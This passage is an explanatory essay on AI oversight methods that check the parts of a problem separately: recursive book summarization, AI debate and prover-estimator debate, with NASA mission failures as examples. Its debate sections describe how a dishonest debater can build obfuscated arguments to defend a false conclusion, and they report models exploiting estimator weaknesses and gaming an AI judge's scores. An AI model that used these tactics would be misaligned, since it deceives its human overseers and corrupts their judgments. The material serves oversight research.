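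As with nested modules, the number of summaries to check grows linearly with the length of the book. Each takes about the same time to check because its input is never longer than a few pages.

To find out what judging one part at a time missed, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 new books and rate the final summaries. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that some human-written summaries also received. But on average, the whole-book summaries scored lower than those at any intermediate level, because errors from each level had accumulated. If four levels of summarizing each kept 90% of the important facts, only 66% would remain. A judge at the top level couldn't notice facts lost at lower levels, since they weren't in the text being summarized.

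Some meanings were also absent from the individual pieces. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, meaning for a dance. The model was given only that passage and earlier summaries, and misinterpreted the request as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also point out that a novel may build up love or resentment through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. Earlier summaries couldn't supply details that the model had already left out.

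Solving a problem in steps can still be much more accurate than solving it all at once. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested expressions. With one level of nesting, the model got 66% right in steps and 15% directly. With three levels, it got 17% right in steps and under 2% directly. GPT-3 is long out of date, so these figures show only that working in steps can improve accuracy without stopping errors from accumulating.

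### When nobody can find the wrong step

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument if an honest debater can point to the half that contains a flaw, then to the flawed half of that half, and so on. Seven such choices are enough to find one wrong step among 100.

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), found a problem with judging one part at a time when they tested debate with people. A dishonest debater could often construct an *obfuscated argument*, in which both sides knew something was wrong but neither knew where.

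Suppose a quick test shows that an enormous number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims the number is prime because it has no prime factor below a certain value and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to find a factor to say which one, and that could take far too long. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments about factors. They were more worried about physics questions, for which they thought they could construct flawed arguments that looked like honest ones. They hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

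They also give a general recipe for defending a false conclusion F. The debater chooses a statement A that nobody can easily judge, then claims "A is true" and "if A is true, F is true". The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way. After seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of which is wrong.

#### One error in 100 steps

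Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and its conclusion follows only if all of them are right. Before checking, the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that every step is right and a 50% chance that exactly one is wrong, which could be any of them. The judge checks steps in random order, never makes a mistake, and has found no error so far.

| Steps checked | Chance that the checks would have found an error | Remaining chance that there is one |
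|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 47% |
| 50 | 50% | 33% |
| 90 | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | 100% | 0% |

The judge has to check about 90 steps to bring the chance of an error below 10%. With 1,000 steps, it would take about 900. Review time still grows linearly, but the debate no longer saves the judge much work.

Real judges also make mistakes. A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of sound steps would raise one false alarm, on average, in an honest argument of 100 steps. A single objection would therefore not show whether the argument was honest. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument if it is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws could make it wrong.

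### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the critic doesn't have to locate the error. One AI, the *prover*, defends an answer. The other, the *estimator*, only gives probabilities. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the true answer is "yes". The prover gets a small starting reward that is higher, on average, the more closely the two agree.
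2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, then divides the question into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. If these imply a different answer to the original question, the prover gains points for having named the right direction or loses points for having named the wrong one.
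4. The prover chooses one subclaim, and they repeat the process for it.
5. In the last round, a person judges one small claim directly. The prover gains or loses according to the gap between that verdict and the estimator's probability.

Suppose the estimator knows that exactly one of the argument's 100 steps is wrong but has no idea which. The prover divides the steps into ten groups of ten. The estimator gives each group a 90% chance of being right. It also reports that exactly one group is wrong, which is consistent with its view that the conclusion is false. The prover chooses a group, and the estimator gives each step in it a 99% chance of being right.

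If the prover answers that 99% is too low, it gains 0.01 points when the person finds the step correct and loses 0.99 points when they find it wrong. The person finds the step correct 99% of the time, so the prover's average gain is zero. The prover can do better only if it has some information about where the error is.

#### The stability condition

An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. An argument is *ρ-stable* if the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. This must hold however the errors are correlated.

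Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. At least ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If ten of them, chosen at random, were always wrong, each supporting study would have a 25% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion would certainly be wrong, so ρ is 4. Now suppose a conclusion requires all ten of its subclaims to be right. If one of them, chosen at random, is always wrong, each subclaim has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion still always fails, so ρ is 10.

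Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With ten parts at each of two levels, that is about 16 debates if ρ is 4 and 100 if ρ is 10. In the second case, a person would judge as many small claims as there are steps. The method therefore saves little work on a proof or a chain of functions in which every step has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and use the new method for less exact claims.

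If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the debate rejects its answer even when that answer is right. This makes the method less useful without making it easier for a dishonest prover to win.

#### What remains unproved or untested

The theorem shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the proof constructs it with a procedure that nobody could run, because it requires the right answers. Training would have to find such an estimator some other way. The limit on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

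The guarantee also covers average performance over many questions. It gives AI systems a reason to answer correctly, but it doesn't give a reviewer a reliable verdict on whether one particular program works. The theorem doesn't show how often honest arguments about practical questions are stable. In an early version, the definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem. Three people who later became co-authors found and fixed the error.

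In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model with about one billion parameters to play the two roles on questions about long passages. They report that the models settled on strategies that exploited weaknesses in the estimator or conveyed little information, rather than learning to reason truthfully. They attribute this to a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what training finds. The result comes from one small model, so it doesn't show whether more capable models would have the same problem. The training rewards also differed from those in the theorem.

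Tests of other forms of debate have been more encouraging. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model trained to get high scores from an AI judge on maths problems kept earning higher scores after its accuracy had started to fall. Training with debate reduced this problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate was better than advice from a single AI only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. AI models acted as judges in all three studies, so none measured how much time debate would save a person.

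### Errors that are absent from every part

A debate can help a judge find a wrong step, but in some failures each part looks correct. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 as it arrived at Mars. According to the *Phase I Report* of NASA's Mishap Investigation Board (1999), one ground program reported the effect of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while the navigation software treated the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators' model gave each firing less than a quarter of its real effect. The spacecraft passed about 57 km above the surface instead of the planned 226 km.

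Someone reading either program alone might have found nothing wrong with its arithmetic. But the project's written interface required newton-seconds, so a reviewer could have found the error by comparing the first program's output with that document, without reading any navigation software. The board found that the developers hadn't used the document properly and that nobody seemed to have tested the program from end to end. Unlike the description of the meter table, which left out the time zone, this document included the necessary fact.

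Another problem was that the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigation team expected, partly because the spacecraft's solar panel was on one side. Some navigators noticed that their figures didn't agree, but their concerns didn't lead to a correction in time. Checking the units would have caught the original error, but wouldn't have made the team better at noticing and investigating the next one.

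Nancy Leveson, who studies the safety of complex systems, argues more generally in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety belongs to a system as a whole, so nobody can say whether a valve is safe without knowing about the plant it is in. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the landing legs produced a false touchdown signal as they unfolded, which made the software shut down the engines too early. On Leveson's account, the legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers hadn't allowed for how the two would interact.

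#### Whether better interfaces would be enough

One reply is that the lander's interface was incomplete. If it had warned that the legs could produce a false signal when they unfolded, a software reviewer could have checked that the software ignored that signal. The same reply works for some requirements that no single part can satisfy. Suppose the twelve meter functions have to finish within an hour and each takes six minutes. No function is obviously too slow, but together they take 72 minutes. If the interface gives each function a five-minute limit, a reviewer can find the problem by timing any one of them.

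In principle, the reply covers every error of this kind, because an interface could list everything about a part that might matter. But such an interface may be as long as the part. A chapter summary that kept every faint sign of resentment would be nearly as long as the chapter, so reading it would save little time. Assume-guarantee reasoning has the same difficulty.

Someone also has to work out what the interface should contain. Before anyone could write down the warning about the legs, they had to think about the legs and the engine software together. Designers don't know in advance which parts to consider together, so they still have to search for unstated dependencies, and the time this takes grows superlinearly with the number of parts. The search takes even longer if three parts can interact, since twelve parts form 220 groups of three. Once an engineer has found a dependency and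 written it down, later reviewers can check it quickly, so the reply is more convincing for familiar kinds of system than for new ones.

### When separate checks are enough

Judging parts separately is quick and reliable for the primality test in the relay, because its short interface contains everything the rest of the program needs. A reviewer can check the test against that interface, then check that the program uses the test correctly. This also works for larger programs if somebody checks both sides of every interface and confirms that the parts together do what the whole program should do.

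In the film-review experiment, separate judgments were often unsound because the judges lacked information from elsewhere in the review. For novels, judging parts separately took far less time than reading the whole book but missed what happened between chapters. Obfuscated arguments pose a different problem, because checking every step would find the error but checking only a few usually won't.

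A team that doesn't know whether separate checks are enough could review a few finished pieces as a whole and count the errors that the separate checks missed, as Wu and colleagues did with 40 books. If a full review takes 50 times as long as the separate checks, doing one for every 50 pieces would double the total review time. An end-to-end test may take even less time. For the Mars Climate Orbiter, comparing the program's figure for one thruster firing with a correct calculation in newton-seconds would have shown that the figure was off by more than a factor of four.
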